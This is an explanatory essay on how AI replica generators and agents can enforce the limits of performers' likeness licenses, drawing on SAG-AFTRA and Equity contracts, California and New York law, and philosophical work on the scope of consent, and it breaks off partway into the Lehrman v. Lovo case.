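# How AI systems should enforce the limits of consent for licensed human likenesses

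## Likeness licenses and the systems that use them

A likeness license is a contract in which a person permits named uses of their likeness and reserves the rest. A likeness is the person's recognizable face, body, voice or manner of moving. Actors, models and athletes have long sold such permissions to advertisers, studios and game makers, who usually received a finished product, such as a photograph, a recording or a day's filming. Buyers now also ask for a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a person's likeness that can be used to produce performances the person never gave. McCoy's *What are digital twins?* describes Coca-Cola's campaign for the 2026 football World Cup, in which an AI-generated José Mourinho, the football manager, debates himself.

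Unlike a recorded potato-chip advertisement, which can only advertise potato chips, a replica built from the same recording will read out whatever anyone types, for any product, in any mood, years later. Enforcing the limits that the performer negotiated therefore depends on the software that runs the replica. That software may be a generator, an AI system that produces images, video or speech from a replica on request, or an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and calls on other tools and services as it goes. Keeping such systems within a license's limits on products, tone, content and duration is partly a contractual problem and partly an engineering one. The two are sometimes hard to reconcile, because a contract's terms can depend on facts that no generator has access to.

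### Replicas and synthetic performers

Definitions of "digital replica" differ on whether the term means a computer program or its output. The Commercials Contract between advertisers and SAG-AFTRA (2025), the US union for screen actors and broadcasters, defines a replica as a program, made from a performer's voice, image or performance, that "can independently generate new performances". *Clone Wars* (Murphy, 2026), written for advertising lawyers, explains that California's labor code defines a replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" of a voice or face, embodied in a recording, image or transmission. New York also requires that a layperson be unable to readily tell the simulation from the real voice or likeness.

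Binker Cosen (2026), in *Illusions of Control*, in effect sides with the union. Her definition covers any persistent, reusable system that refers to a specific person and generates that person's voice, appearance or behavior without a live performance. The output need not be realistic, so a system that generates a cartoonish rendering of an actor's face can qualify. Murphy treats such cases as open under both state statutes. For enforcement, the program is a more useful focus than a single output, because one program can produce any number of outputs, and each may fall inside or outside the license.

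The boundary between digital replicas and ordinary editing is still unsettled. The Commercials Contract lets producers keep using digital techniques they used before. In the contract's examples, a producer may recolor a performer's shirt or add an echo to the voice without fresh consent, but may not change the performer's accent. Loeb & Loeb's *AI Issues with Talent and Production Roundtable* (2026) reports that advertisers, agencies and talent representatives meeting in July 2026, a year into the contract, were still working out what counts as a replica and what counts as a historical technology.

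A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure that looks or sounds human but is not recognizable as any real person. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actor that caused a dispute in Hollywood in 2025. Comparing synthetic performers with replicas of real people, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities", and that the main difference is the consent and pay owed to the person behind a replica. A synthetic performer has no such person behind it, so there is no likeness license to enforce as long as the figure stays unrecognizable. Murphy notes that the right of publicity, the state-law right to control commercial use of one's identity, covers lookalikes and soundalikes however an advertiser produces them.

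### Licenses, releases, assignments and jobs

In a likeness license, a performer keeps the right to their likeness and lets a licensee, such as a studio, advertiser or game maker, use it in listed ways. Those uses are the scope of the license. Several other documents are mistaken for likeness licenses. In a release, a person gives up the right to sue over a use, and often over any use. In an assignment, the person transfers the right to their likeness, and the buyer then decides what to permit. Under an employment contract, an employer pays for work and usually owns what the work produces.

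Real contracts mix these forms, and a contract's label is weak evidence of its terms. Murphy gives a sample clause in which the performer grants "the unlimited right" to use their name, likeness, voice and persona, altered as the client likes, in all media, forever, "throughout the universe". The clause is worded as a grant of permission but reserves nothing, so a generator that received it would have no limits to check. Murphy advises advertisers that such clauses will not work for replicas, in part because New York, California and Illinois refuse to enforce some replica clauses that lack a reasonably specific description of the intended use.

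SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract also distinguishes a license from a job. *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), the union's bulletin to members, separates employment-based replicas from independently created ones. A producer creates an employment-based replica in connection with a performer's work on a particular film or series. An independently created replica does not come from a particular production that employed the performer, and it appears in a production on which the performer is not otherwise working. A performer may own an independently created replica and license it out. The employer owns an employment-based replica, along with everything else made on the job, but cannot use it on another project without the performer's consent. A replica that a producer first made for a specific picture stays employment-based permanently.

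In 2026 the union and the studios changed the terms for both employment-based and independently created replicas, in an agreement that members ratified that June. Producers can now build a replica from the ordinary footage of a shoot, without a scanning session. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists a clause confirming that these "no scan" replicas are also employment-based. Pay for independently created replicas had been freely negotiable. The agreement sets the day-performer rate as the minimum and adds residuals, the payments for reuse, where a human performer would have earned them.

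A studio can therefore own a replica outright and still have no right to use it for a particular project. A generator cannot infer consent from the fact that someone has uploaded a replica or has the password to one. SAG-AFTRA's (2026) form for commercials has separate sections for consent to create a replica and consent to use an existing one, and both refer to a table of permitted uses. If the parties leave that table blank, the producer may not generate new performances, whatever the performer signed about scanning, and may only continue the older editing practices.

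### From performer to audience

At least three parties stand between the performer and the listener. The developer builds or hosts the replica and the model that runs it. The licensee requests outputs. A platform, such as a radio network, streaming service, or social media site, distributes them to an audience that knows nothing about the contract.

SAG-AFTRA's 2024 arrangement with Narrativ, an online marketplace for audio advertisements, shows how the licensing chain can work. A performer registered and supplied a short voice recording, from which Narrativ made the replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The performer set a price and could opt out of whole categories of advertisement. A brand that wanted the voice had to name the product and submit the draft advertisement, and the performer then approved or denied the request, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Deal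 Allows Members to Safely License Digital Voice Replicas for Audio Ads*. Having the developer refer each proposed use to the performer is close to the best protection a performer can have. But it requires a human decision for every advertisement, so it suits a voice actor with a few clients better than a campaign that needs ten thousand variants quickly.

Most chains are longer. The commercials form has separate blanks for the advertising agency, producer and advertiser, and staff at any of them might type the request. One company can also hold more than one role. Under an addendum that SAG-AFTRA (2024) made with Narrativ, the company became the employer for a job when the brand had not signed the union's contract. The word "license" can also refer to different documents. In a contract for a base voice model, SAG-AFTRA (2024) uses it for the permission that a developer gives its customers,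 which is separate from the document the performer signed, so a customer can hold a valid software license without having a likeness license.

### Four points where a use can be stopped

To make a voice replica, a developer takes a base speech model, which already captures how human voices work in general, and adapts it with recordings of one person. Binker Cosen reports that ElevenLabs, a voice-software company, asks for ten to thirty seconds of audio. Developers make face replicas in the same way, adapting an image or video model with photographs or footage that show the person's features and how they move. There are four stages at which to intervene: training the base model, building the replica, generating an output, and publishing it.

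At the training stage, a performer can refuse to supply recordings or negotiate terms for them. Ethovox, a company owned and run by voice actors, agreed to pay union members session fees and a share of revenue for the life of its base model, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Deal on AI Protections With Digital Replica Company Ethovox*. Film actors have less say over footage that a studio already owns. Under the 2026 agreement, a studio that sells an outside company the right to train a public, commercial generative system on their performances must notify the union in writing and meet with it on request. Performers cannot refuse only particular uses at this stage, because there is not yet a product, script or country for a license term to apply to.

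When building a replica, the developer can require proof that the right person agreed. Binker Cosen notes that Synthesia, which makes video avatars, asks for a live recording of consent from the person who appears in the footage. A check like this keeps strangers from copying a voice they have no claim to, but it doesn't stop someone from later using a properly built replica for the wrong product.

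Developers put most of their controls at the generation stage, when the license terms are first applied to a specific request. Binker Cosen finds that safeguards typically act on prompts and outputs and leave the replica itself unchanged. Automated checks let some prohibited uses through and block some legitimate ones. Users also adapt by rewording the request, splitting a task into stages, or moving part of the work to another tool.

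By the time of publication, the licensee has the file, and the developer may have no control over it. The platform can still decline to run it, but platforms mostly focus on issues other than license terms. The policies that Murphy collects from YouTube, TikTok, Meta and LinkedIn concern the labeling of realistic synthetic content, and X's concerns deception and harm. An advertisement can therefore carry a correct AI label and still breach the performer's license.

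The earlier a system blocks a use, the more it prevents, but the less information it has. Once the advertisement is finished, the system can check the advertisement itself, and sometimes the country and the date, but copies already exist.

### The snack license

In a hypothetical contract, a voice actor licenses a replica of their voice to one snack company. The company may use it for potato-chip advertisements in the United States and Canada, in a cheerful tone, with no politics, alcohol or sexual content. The license runs for twelve months from January 1, 2026, and the company may not sublicense it (pass its permission on to anyone else). The actor reserves all other uses.

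On the union's commercials form, the company and its chips would go in the column for agency, producer and product. The table has no column for territory, tone or forbidden subjects, so the parties would have to write those into the free-text description of use. For a price comparison, the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and agencies, publishes rates in its *AI and Dynamic Audio Commercial Waiver* (2026) for audio advertisements that software adjusts to the listener's location, weather or time of day. From April 2026, an advertiser owes $600.60 for each commercial a replica generates and $1,670.15 for a year of digital use. One advertisement running all year therefore comes to $2,270.75, before health and retirement contributions and any fee for customized versions.

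A request to the generator contains a script, a login and an instruction about delivery. Only some of the license's terms can be checked against these.

| Term | What the generator has | What lies outside it |
|---|---|---|
| One snack company | The account that sent the request | Who is using the account, and for whom |
| Potato-chip advertisements | Products named in the script | Whose brand it is, and whether the recording ends up in an advertisement |
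| United States and Canada | The country the requester states or connects from | Where the advertisement runs |
| Cheerful tone | The wording and the sound of the generated speech | Music, pictures and edits that come later |
| No politics, alcohol or sexual content | The words of the script | What the finished advertisement shows and what surrounds it |
| Twelve months from January 1, 2026 | The date of generation | The dates on which the advertisement runs |
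| No sublicensing | Very little | Any deal between the company and a third party |

The limit on the date of generation is easy to enforce because the system only has to check a clock. The generator can also refuse a script that compares the chips to a cold beer, since the script explicitly mentions alcohol. But it has no reason to refuse the line "Game night starts with a crunch," which sells chips and breaks no rule. If an editor then lays that line over footage of a beer cooler, the license is broken even though the generator handled the request correctly.

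Limits on territory and sublicensing are harder to enforce because permitted and prohibited requests can look identical. An agency employee in Toronto might send the same request for an advertisement in Toronto as for one in London. A request from an agency that the snack company has hired also looks the same as one from an agency to which it has quietly sold its access. The developer can require the licensee to declare the country, the client and the planned dates before the system generates anything. The system can then check the declaration against the license, and the actor can hold the company to it, but the declaration doesn't show where the advertisement ran.

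## What a performer's consent covers

Suppose that in June 2026 the snack company asks the generator for a cheerful potato-chip advertisement in French, to run in Quebec. The actor speaks no French and recorded only English, but the replica can speak both languages. The license names the product, the countries, the tone and the dates, but not the language. It reserves all other uses to the actor, but that may not rule out the French advertisement, because the company can argue that the license already covers it as an advertisement in Canada.

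The philosopher Tom Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021) is about what determines which things a person has agreed to, which is the general form of this disagreement. Scope might depend on what the person intended, what they communicated, or what the evidence supports, and Dougherty defends the last of these.

### Intention, communication and evidence

A company ordinarily has a duty not to make people appear to say things they haven't said, and an actor who consents releases it from part of that duty. In *The Permissive Intention Principle*, a chapter of the book, Dougherty calls the intention to grant such a release a permissive intention, and sets out the case for letting the content of that intention determine the scope of the consent. The case rests on autonomy. Control over whether one consents is worth little without control over what one consents to, so the consent should cover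 what the actor intended it to cover. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) dispute an earlier position of Dougherty's, arguing that consent is simply an attitude and can exist even if the person never communicates it.

If the actor had only English in mind, the intention account puts the French advertisement outside the license, even though nobody at the company could have known that. More likely, the actor never thought about language. Dougherty suggests treating an intention as a contrast between two sets of possible interactions, which helps a little. On this view, the actor's consent covers the French advertisement if they divided permitted from forbidden uses by product and country, but not if they were thinking of "the sort of thing I could have recorded myself." Other people couldn't tell which distinction the actor had in mind, and the signed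 license would be the same in both cases.

On the communication account, the scope of consent is set by the message that got across. If the actor told their agent "English only" and the agent forgot to tell the company, the restriction doesn't limit the license, whatever the actor intended. The account is harder to apply when the parties understand the same words differently. If the company took "Canada" to include advertising in French and the actor didn't, it is hard to say what message got across. Licensing chains make this worse because the agent and the company's lawyer did the communicating, while the person who types the request may be an agency employee who has never read the license.

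On Dougherty's evidential account, consent covers a use if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting the actor as intending to permit it. This includes both the evidence at hand and the better evidence that a properly careful company would have gathered. For the French advertisement, the evidence at hand is inconclusive because the license covers a country with a large French-speaking audience, but every recording is in English. A careful company would email the agent. If the agent would have said no, the advertisement is outside the license, even if the company never asked.

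Whether the actor consented is arguably a separate question from whether the company took enough care to find out. Suppose the company asks the actor's agent, who confuses two clients and says yes. The company now has evidence of consent that the actor never meant to give. It seems more natural to say that the company used the voice without consent but wasn't to blame than to say that the actor consented. The distinction matters because the advertisement can keep running if the actor consented, but if the company made an innocent mistake, it should take the advertisement down once it learns the truth.

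An enforcement system, though, can act only on evidence of what the performer agreed to. Courts generally read a contract by what its words and circumstances would convey to a reasonable person, and a generator has even less evidence, just the text of the license and the request. Dougherty's account at least gives a workable rule that when a license doesn't settle whether a use is allowed and someone could easily ask, the system shouldn't treat the silence as permission. It should hold the French request and refer it to the actor. The intention account explains why the actor should decide, rather than whoever manages the snack company's login.

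### From blanket consent to a single output

How often anyone has to ask depends on how much a performer agrees to at once.

| Consent | In the snack case | What the generator has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket | Any use of the voice, forever | Nothing |
| Category | Potato-chip advertisements | Whether a new script belongs to the category |
| Project | One named campaign | Whether the request belongs to that campaign |
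| Single output | One approved script | Whether the text matches the approved text |

The snack license is a category consent with conditions. Narrativ's marketplace combined category and single-output consent. Category consent is convenient for both sides, but it commits the performer to future members of the category. The snack company might launch a brand next month that the actor would find embarrassing, and the license would already cover it.

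SAG-AFTRA's 2024 agreement with Replica Studios, a company that makes AI voices, requires a performer's consent for each named game that uses their voice replica. A sequel therefore needs new consent, even if the same studio makes it with the same character. Software can easily enforce this rule by comparing the title in the license with the title in the request to use the replica.

Consent to the use of a voice in a named game limits where the voice appears but not what it says. The game may contain thousands of lines, and its maker may keep adding to it for years. The union's later contract for video games requires more than a title. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the employer must describe the use with reasonable specificity, including whether the replica will generate speech in real time, as a chatbot does, and whether it will handle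 sensitive content. Real-time generation matters a great deal to the scope of consent because nobody, including the game's writers, knows in advance what the replica will say.

The negotiations for that contract also dealt with old recordings. According to SAG-AFTRA's (2025) comparison of the proposals, the union wanted the rules to cover every new use of a replica or generative AI after a start date, regardless of when the performer did the underlying work, while the employers' text covered services and recordings made after the start date. The difference matters because a developer can build a good voice replica from sessions recorded in 2015, when neither side was thinking about replicas. The union's proposal would require the producer to ask for consent now, instead of leaving the performer to look for protection in a 2015 contract. The union said its other agreements already cover new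 uses of old recordings.

### The film and television contracts

The 2023 contract between SAG-AFTRA and the film and television studios handles consent project by project. According to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, written for members who were about to vote on the contract, a producer who wants to scan a performer must give 48 hours' notice, or notice at hiring if the performer is hired less than 48 hours before the scan. The producer must also provide a reasonably specific description of the intended use. The consent has to stand out from the rest of the contract, and the performer must sign or initial it separately, so a single signature at the end of the contract isn't enough even if the consent paragraph is in bold.

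A performer can consent once to the use of a replica in several episodes of a series, if the producer identifies each episode and describes the use in each. If the plan changes, the producer has to ask for consent again. For example, a producer who obtained consent to put an actor's face on a stunt double in the fourth episode needs new consent to use the same replica to give the character a new speech in the sixth, even though the project, the character and the owner of the replica are the same.

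Members asked whether the word "reasonably" would let producers give vague descriptions. SAG-AFTRA answered that an arbitrator would still require a specific description. The union made this prediction while recommending its own deal, and it cited no decision in support. The requirement to identify each episode probably protects performers more than the "reasonably" wording does, because anyone can check whether an episode is on the list.

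The 2023 contract also had exceptions, and much of the 2026 agreement narrows them. One exception covered alterations to a performance the actor had given. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* (2023), a producer needs consent to alter a performance digitally unless the result stays as performed or as scripted. The contract did not say which script. For example, an actor might film a scene in which her character forgives her brother. If the writers decided during editing that she shouldn't forgive him and wrote a new page, the producer could alter her lines to match it and call the result "scripted".

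The 2026 agreement no longer allows this. The Association of Talent Agents explains that "scripted" now refers only to a script the performer had received by the last day they performed the scene. The producer may still use a replica to fix a fluffed line from that script. This is one of the few consent terms a machine could apply almost directly, because applying it means comparing a line of dialogue with a script whose date and recipient are known.

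In 2023 the parties also made an exception for dubbing. Producers could use a replica to render a performance in another language without asking the performer because, the union said, older contract terms and standard practice already allowed dubbing. The 2026 agreement requires the performer's consent for this use in productions that begin principal photography on or after July 1, 2027. Neither rule governs the snack company's French advertisement, since commercials have their own contract. But the change is evidence that performers regard a new language as a separate use, and on Dougherty's account a careful company would consider it before assuming that the actor doesn't mind.

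Under the 2023 terms, a producer who built a replica from ordinary footage, without a scan, could also have argued that it was independently created. SAG-AFTRA described employment-based replicas as those created with the performer's participation. The argument would have mattered because producers need no consent for an independently created replica where the First Amendment protects the use, such as in satire, criticism or a docudrama. The 2026 clause on no-scan replicas rules out that argument.

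A performer who stands in a scanning rig knows that somebody is making a copy, but one whose replica is made from the day's footage may learn of it only when the producer asks to use it. Even a performer who is scanned may not know why. Under the 2026 agreement, a producer must have an "articulable business reason" for seeking consent to scan but doesn't have to volunteer it, so a performer who wants to know the reason would need to ask before signing.

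### Equity and Pact

In Britain, performers rely more on contracts. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) cites a government report that UK law provides no general right to a person's image. Equity, the British performers' union, negotiates film and television terms with Pact, which represents most of the country's production companies. In a non-binding ballot in December 2025, 99.6% of the Equity members who voted said they were prepared to refuse scanning on set, IBC reported. Pact said it had already offered terms consistent with those in other countries and that Equity wanted protections beyond those, according to Screen Daily. After the American agreement passed in June 2026, Equity said it would accept no less than "the global industry standard", according to Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries*.

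Under a deal Equity reached in November 2026, producers would need permission to use an actor's replica in a specific project, rather than "blanket consent" (Cedar News, *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'*, 2026). EconoTimes, relaying the Guardian, adds that performers would be paid when producers use their replicas. The deal does not explicitly protect against the use of performances to train AI systems, although Equity had asked for informed consent there too. The union recommended acceptance, and almost 8,000 members could vote between November 16 and 30 (Creamer, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*, 2026). The terms would run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

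Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, told Creamer that these were "the best AI provisions in the business". Equity's public summary confirms that there are likeness protections but doesn't give their detailed terms, so his claim is hard to assess. Much depends on what counts as a project. If a six-season drama is one project, permission for a project comes close to the blanket consent the deal is supposed to end. The American contract avoids this by requiring the producer to list episodes, but press accounts of the British one don't mention an equivalent.

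### When California and New York void a clause

Union contracts bind only the employers who have agreed to them. California's AB 2602 and a parallel New York law, both in effect since January 2025, apply more widely, to agreements for personal or professional services. Neither law requires specific consent for every use of a replica, though people sometimes describe them that way. What each does is refuse to enforce a contract term on new performances by a replica if three conditions all hold:

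1. The term allows someone to create and use a digital replica in place of work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. The term lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
3. The person had no lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms stated clearly in a document that the person signed or initialed, and no union whose collective agreement expressly deals with digital replicas.

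A contract term fails under these two statutes only if all three conditions hold. For example, a clause fails if a voice actor with no lawyer or union signs it and it allows "any and all uses" of a replica so that an advertiser can skip the next recording session. If a lawyer negotiated the same clause and the actor initialed clear terms, it stands under both statutes, however vaguely it describes the uses. It also stands if the actor had no lawyer but the text described the uses properly.

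The first condition may be the most awkward for AI systems. Suppose the snack company generates ten thousand versions of an advertisement, each greeting listeners in a different town. No actor would have recorded them all, so the company could argue that the replica isn't replacing work the actor would otherwise have done. The actor could answer that they would have recorded at least one version, and that the replica replaced that work. A likeness license that only grants rights over an existing replica, and involves no services, may also fall outside both laws.

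Under a further exception in California, a missing description of the uses doesn't make a term unenforceable if those uses are consistent with the contract and the fundamental character of what the performer recorded. This protects routine post-production, much as the film contract's rule on scripted alterations does.

Neither statute defines "reasonably specific", so the union contracts are the best available guide to what a good description contains. Under the film contract, a description should cover the episode and the manner of use. Under the games contract, it should cover real-time generation and sensitive content. The snack license does well by those standards because it specifies the product, territory, tone, exclusions and dates, but it doesn't specify whether the replica may speak French. A description can be specific enough to make a consent valid and still leave its scope unclear,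 so a developer needs to check validity and scope separately. Validity may also depend on facts that the developer can't learn from the wording of the license or from any request, such as whether a lawyer negotiated the deal.

### Specific consent and informed consent

The argument behind all of these rules is that only specific consent is informed. To give informed consent to a use, a person has to understand the things about it that would affect their decision, which for a replica include the product, the words and the audience. Someone who signs a blanket clause can't know any of these, because nobody has yet chosen the product or written the words. They therefore haven't given informed consent to an advertisement that appears four years later.

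Taken strictly, the argument would also mean that an actor who joins a long-running series gives uninformed consent, because the actor doesn't know what the writers will do with the character in the third season. Few people would agree, since the actor understands the range of what might happen and accepts it. But the actor also reads each script before performing it and can object, or even walk off the set. A performer whose replica is used doesn't get that chance, which is the best reason for asking more of replica licenses than of ordinary acting contracts. The license's description of the replica's use has to provide some of the protection that the performer's presence used to provide. It needn't list every detail, only those that might have led the performer to refuse.

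Producers object that this is too expensive and restrictive. Films change in the edit, and a rule that required the performer's approval for every change would give dozens of people a say over the final cut. The burden would be greater in advertising. If the snack actor spent one minute on each of ten thousand scripts, the review would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks, and would cancel much of the saving that made the replica attractive. Performers may lose as well. The government report that EconoTimes cites found that authorized replicas can create income for performers while lowering producers' costs, but neither side will benefit from a license that is too tedious to use.

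This objection is strong against single-output consent but much weaker against project consent. Producers already plan by project and contact performers to agree on pay. The 2023 film contract allows some flexibility without a blanket clause, since one round of consent can cover a list of episodes and alterations that stick to the script need no consent. The advertiser with ten thousand variants could ask the actor to approve a template and the list of towns to be inserted. The actor could review both in perhaps half an hour and learn nearly everything that the full set of scripts would show.

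Weak bargaining power is the more troubling objection, because describing the use more specifically doesn't address it. SAG-AFTRA acknowledges that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't consent to a replica, and adds that producers also made scanning a condition of employment before the contract, only less openly. A performer may therefore understand exactly how the replica will be used, dislike it, and sign anyway because they need the money.

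Often the pressure on a performer comes from not knowing whether refusing will lose them the part, rather than from a threat. Dougherty, in separate work on consent given while the future is unknown, points out that most writing on coerced consent has concentrated on cases of full information, such as an explicit threat. Much less has been written on whether consent is valid when a person gives it because refusing seems risky. Casting closely fits this second case. A producer may have no intention of punishing a refusal, but the performer has no way to find out and agrees as a precaution.

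Requiring producers to ask for consent later helps somewhat. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the video game contract bars employers, for most uses, from obtaining consent for future games when they first hire a performer, so they have to negotiate it later. By then the performer has been paid for the first game, and players may know the character by that voice, so the performer has less to lose from a refusal and the studio has more. An unknown actor with one small role gains little from the delay, since the studio can recast the role. Collective terms probably matter more for that actor, because a producer can replace one person who refuses a scan far more easily than it can replace nearly everyone in the union.

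California and New York let a vaguely worded license stand if the performer had representation, which makes sense only if the representative has some bargaining power. A well-known actor's lawyer can strike out a blanket clause or get a high price for it. A lawyer for someone with two days' work on a film can explain the same clause, but the client must still sign it or lose the job. The representation requirement treats both clients alike, and neither a generator nor the company that runs it can determine which kind of negotiation produced a license. Project-by-project consent at least limits the damage, because permission given under pressure covers only one production and the next producer has to ask again.

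## Permitted products, media and purposes

A performer's consent has an obvious boundary in a film or television series, but rarely in advertising. A snack company may run one slogan for years in dozens of versions and introduce a new flavor during that time, so its contracts usually limit consent by product. To enforce this limit, a generator has to determine whether each request is for a product the performer agreed to advertise.

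### The product-line rule

SAG-AFTRA's 2025 Commercials Contract sets minimum pay and conditions for union members who appear in advertisements. It runs for three years from April 1, 2025. A companion contract covers audio advertisements such as the snack actor's and has the same AI terms, according to SAG-AFTRA's summary for members.

Under Item 68, which covers digital replicas, a producer can ask for consent to future commercials for which it hasn't yet hired the performer. The replica may appear in one of these only if the performance fits the reasonably specific description that the performer agreed to, and the advertiser and product line are the same as in the original commercial. Production must also start within the original's maximum period of use, which is the longest a commercial may run before the producer needs consent again (normally 24 months). Each new commercial counts as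 a new job, for which the performer normally earns the usual fees for use plus one and a half session fees. A session fee is the basic payment for a day's filming or recording.

These conditions restrict what a producer may ask for in advance. If yogurt, cheese and ice cream are different product lines, the contract doesn't let a performer consent to all three at once, even if the performer wants to. The producer has to ask separately for consent to a cheese commercial when it has one to make.

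The contract's example is a commercial for a light yogurt. The performer agrees to a description in which their character floats, to represent the yogurt's lightness. The producer may later generate a performance in which the character flies or rides a magic carpet, because both convey floating. A performance of the character meditating on a mountaintop needs new consent, even though the existing consent covers the yogurt, the advertiser and the dates.

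Software can easily check the advertiser and the production date, but the description is harder to apply. A copywriter could argue that meditation also conveys lightness, and a generator would need more than the word "floats" to determine that the performer hadn't agreed to that use. Software can check the product line reliably once somebody has decided which products belong to it.

### Toothpaste, toothpowder and shampoo

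Item 68 doesn't define "product line." The contract's older editing rules are a useful guide because writing them required advertisers and the union to agree on which products count as alike. Those rules cover edits to commercials, not replicas. They determine when a changed commercial counts as a new one, for which the performers earn a new set of fees.

One of these rules lets a producer change the opening or ending of a commercial to feature a different product, if both products carry the same brand name and are of the same type and class. Toothpaste and toothpowder are of the same type and class, but toothpaste and shampoo are not. Canned corn and canned peas are also of the same type and class, but canned peas and canned chicken are not.

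The examples matter because the phrase "type and class" doesn't specify how broad a class should be. Toothpaste and shampoo are both toiletries, and peas and chicken are both canned food, so a developer who relied on a supermarket's product categories could easily put each pair in the same class. The examples rule this out, and a system that applies the rule needs either the examples themselves or a product list based on them.

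Matching brand names isn't enough either. Under the contract, a Unilever mayonnaise is one product even though the company sells it as Hellmann's in some areas and Best Foods in others. In another example, a producer re-edits a commercial for three Walker truck models so that it ends on a fourth vehicle, the Walker Clarity. The result is a new commercial, even though the brand and slogan stay the same.

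Other editing examples suggest how broad a product line is. A plug-in air freshener and a reed diffuser from the same brand belong to one line. For a fee, a producer can swap one for the other, or change the scent, without making a new commercial, as long as the message stays the same. The original commercial is about hiding the smell of a cat's litter box from guests. It becomes a new commercial if the producer removes the cat and sells the diffuser as the fastest way to freshen a home.

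Under item 68, a producer that has made a commercial with a replica can make the edits that the editing rules allow without giving notice or asking for consent again, provided it pays any editing fees due. A performer who consents to a commercial for one yogurt flavor may therefore see it edited into a commercial for another. The contract's examples don't include a replica that speaks a new product name, so it seems safer to treat a newly generated line as a new performance, which has to meet item 68's conditions, than as an edit.

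Treating the editing rules as rules of consent would cause mistakes. For example, they allow a producer to add a foreign-language voice-over to a commercial, but this does not settle the snack company's request for a French advertisement. Making the original actor's replica speak French is quite different from putting a French speaker's voice over an existing commercial.

### Four requests from the snack company

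The snack license covers potato-chip advertisements. Suppose the company asks to use the actor's voice to advertise a new chip flavor, sell a dip from the same brand, promote the chips inside a film, and recruit staff.

| Request | Snack license | Item 68 | Editing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip flavor | Inside | Inside, if it fits the description | A variant of the same product, for a fee |
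| Dip from the same brand | Outside | Depends on how broad the product line is | Probably a different type and class |
| Chips promoted inside a film | Probably outside | Outside, since a film isn't a commercial | Not relevant |
| Job advertisement | Outside | Probably outside, since it sells no product | A new commercial, since the message differs |

The new flavor is the easiest case, but it can still breach other terms. A beer-and-cheddar chip would pass the product test but might breach the exclusion of alcohol. A lentil chip would probably be in the same product line, but the snack license doesn't cover it because it isn't a potato chip.

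Chips and dip are often eaten together, but they are less alike than canned corn and canned peas. If a person has consented only to chip advertisements, a request for an advertisement that sells only dip is easy to refuse. A chip advertisement that ends "even better with our new onion dip" is harder, because it sells both. The generator could allow scripts that mention dip in general and hold any script that promotes a second product by name.

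For the film, suppose the company pays a studio to have a character switch on a radio and hear the actor's voice praising the chips, in a script that could match a permitted advertisement word for word. The company might argue that a paid placement is an advertisement, but the actor agreed to twelve months, and a film can circulate for decades. Under the Commercials Contract, consent to a replica in commercials doesn't extend to other kinds of production, so the producer would have to negotiate the film separately.

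Searching a script for the right names isn't enough, as the job advertisement shows. "Come and work where the crunch is made" could come from the right company, have a cheerful tone, and mention potato chips, but it advertises a job. The actor might like the chips and still not want to vouch for the company as an employer, especially during a labor dispute at the factory. A better test is what the advertiser wants the listener to buy or do. A language model can usually determine that from the script, and the developer can then compare the answer with the list of permitted products.

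### Medium, territory and purpose

A product limit restricts what the licensee can use a recording to sell. A license can also limit the recording's medium, the audience's location, and the purpose of the use. These limits are independent. The company could use the same fifteen seconds of speech about the same chips on radio or a website, in Toronto or London, and to sell chips or impress investors.

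Advertisers keep track of medium and territory because their payments depend on both. Under the Commercials Contract, a year on streaming platforms costs $10,000 for each main on-camera performer. A year of television commercials booked station by station costs $7,200 across all markets, but $4,000 if the advertiser leaves out New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. A developer can ask to see the payment records. If the snack company has paid only for websites, a request for a radio version should be questioned. Somebody may also notice an advertisement that airs on the wrong station. The union and the advertisers plan to seek a grant for an automated monitoring service.

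Purpose is the hardest of the four to enforce because it depends on what people do with a recording after they have it. If the snack company generates "Game night starts with a crunch" to play in a marketing meeting, it gets the same audio file as it would for a national broadcast. The employee who requests the file may intend it as a test, and a colleague may put it on the air six months later. Outsiders also can't see some uses. The Commercials Contract bars producers from using performers' work under it to train generative AI without the union's consent, but a company can train a model without publishing anything.

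One response is to require consent for every purpose, including internal ones. The yogurt example does this for a "non-air demo," a trial commercial that the public never sees. If the producer wants the replica to read the demo's voice-over, it must get the performer's consent to a new description and pay one and a half session fees. The new description is needed because the original one was for an on-camera performance. Since a test isn't free, the producer has less reason to call something a test. But the performer still depends on the producer to say what the recording is for.

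### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sued Lovo, a company that sells AI-generated voice-overs by subscription, over recordings it had bought from them for what they say were limited purposes. The fullest account is *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), in which the judge had to take the actors' allegations as true because Lovo was asking the court to dismiss the suit before trial.

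Lovo's representatives approached both actors under screen names on Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace. In October 2019 one of them, whom the actors identify as a Lovo co-founder, told Sage that the recordings were "test scripts for radio ads" that would stay inside the company and so would "not require rights of any sort." Sage asked whether the recordings would be broadcast and received the same assurance. Lovo paid her $400. In May 2020 a Lovo employee told Lehrman that his recordings were for internal, academic research only. Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the company wouldn't use the scripts for anything else, then delivered the recordings for $1,200.

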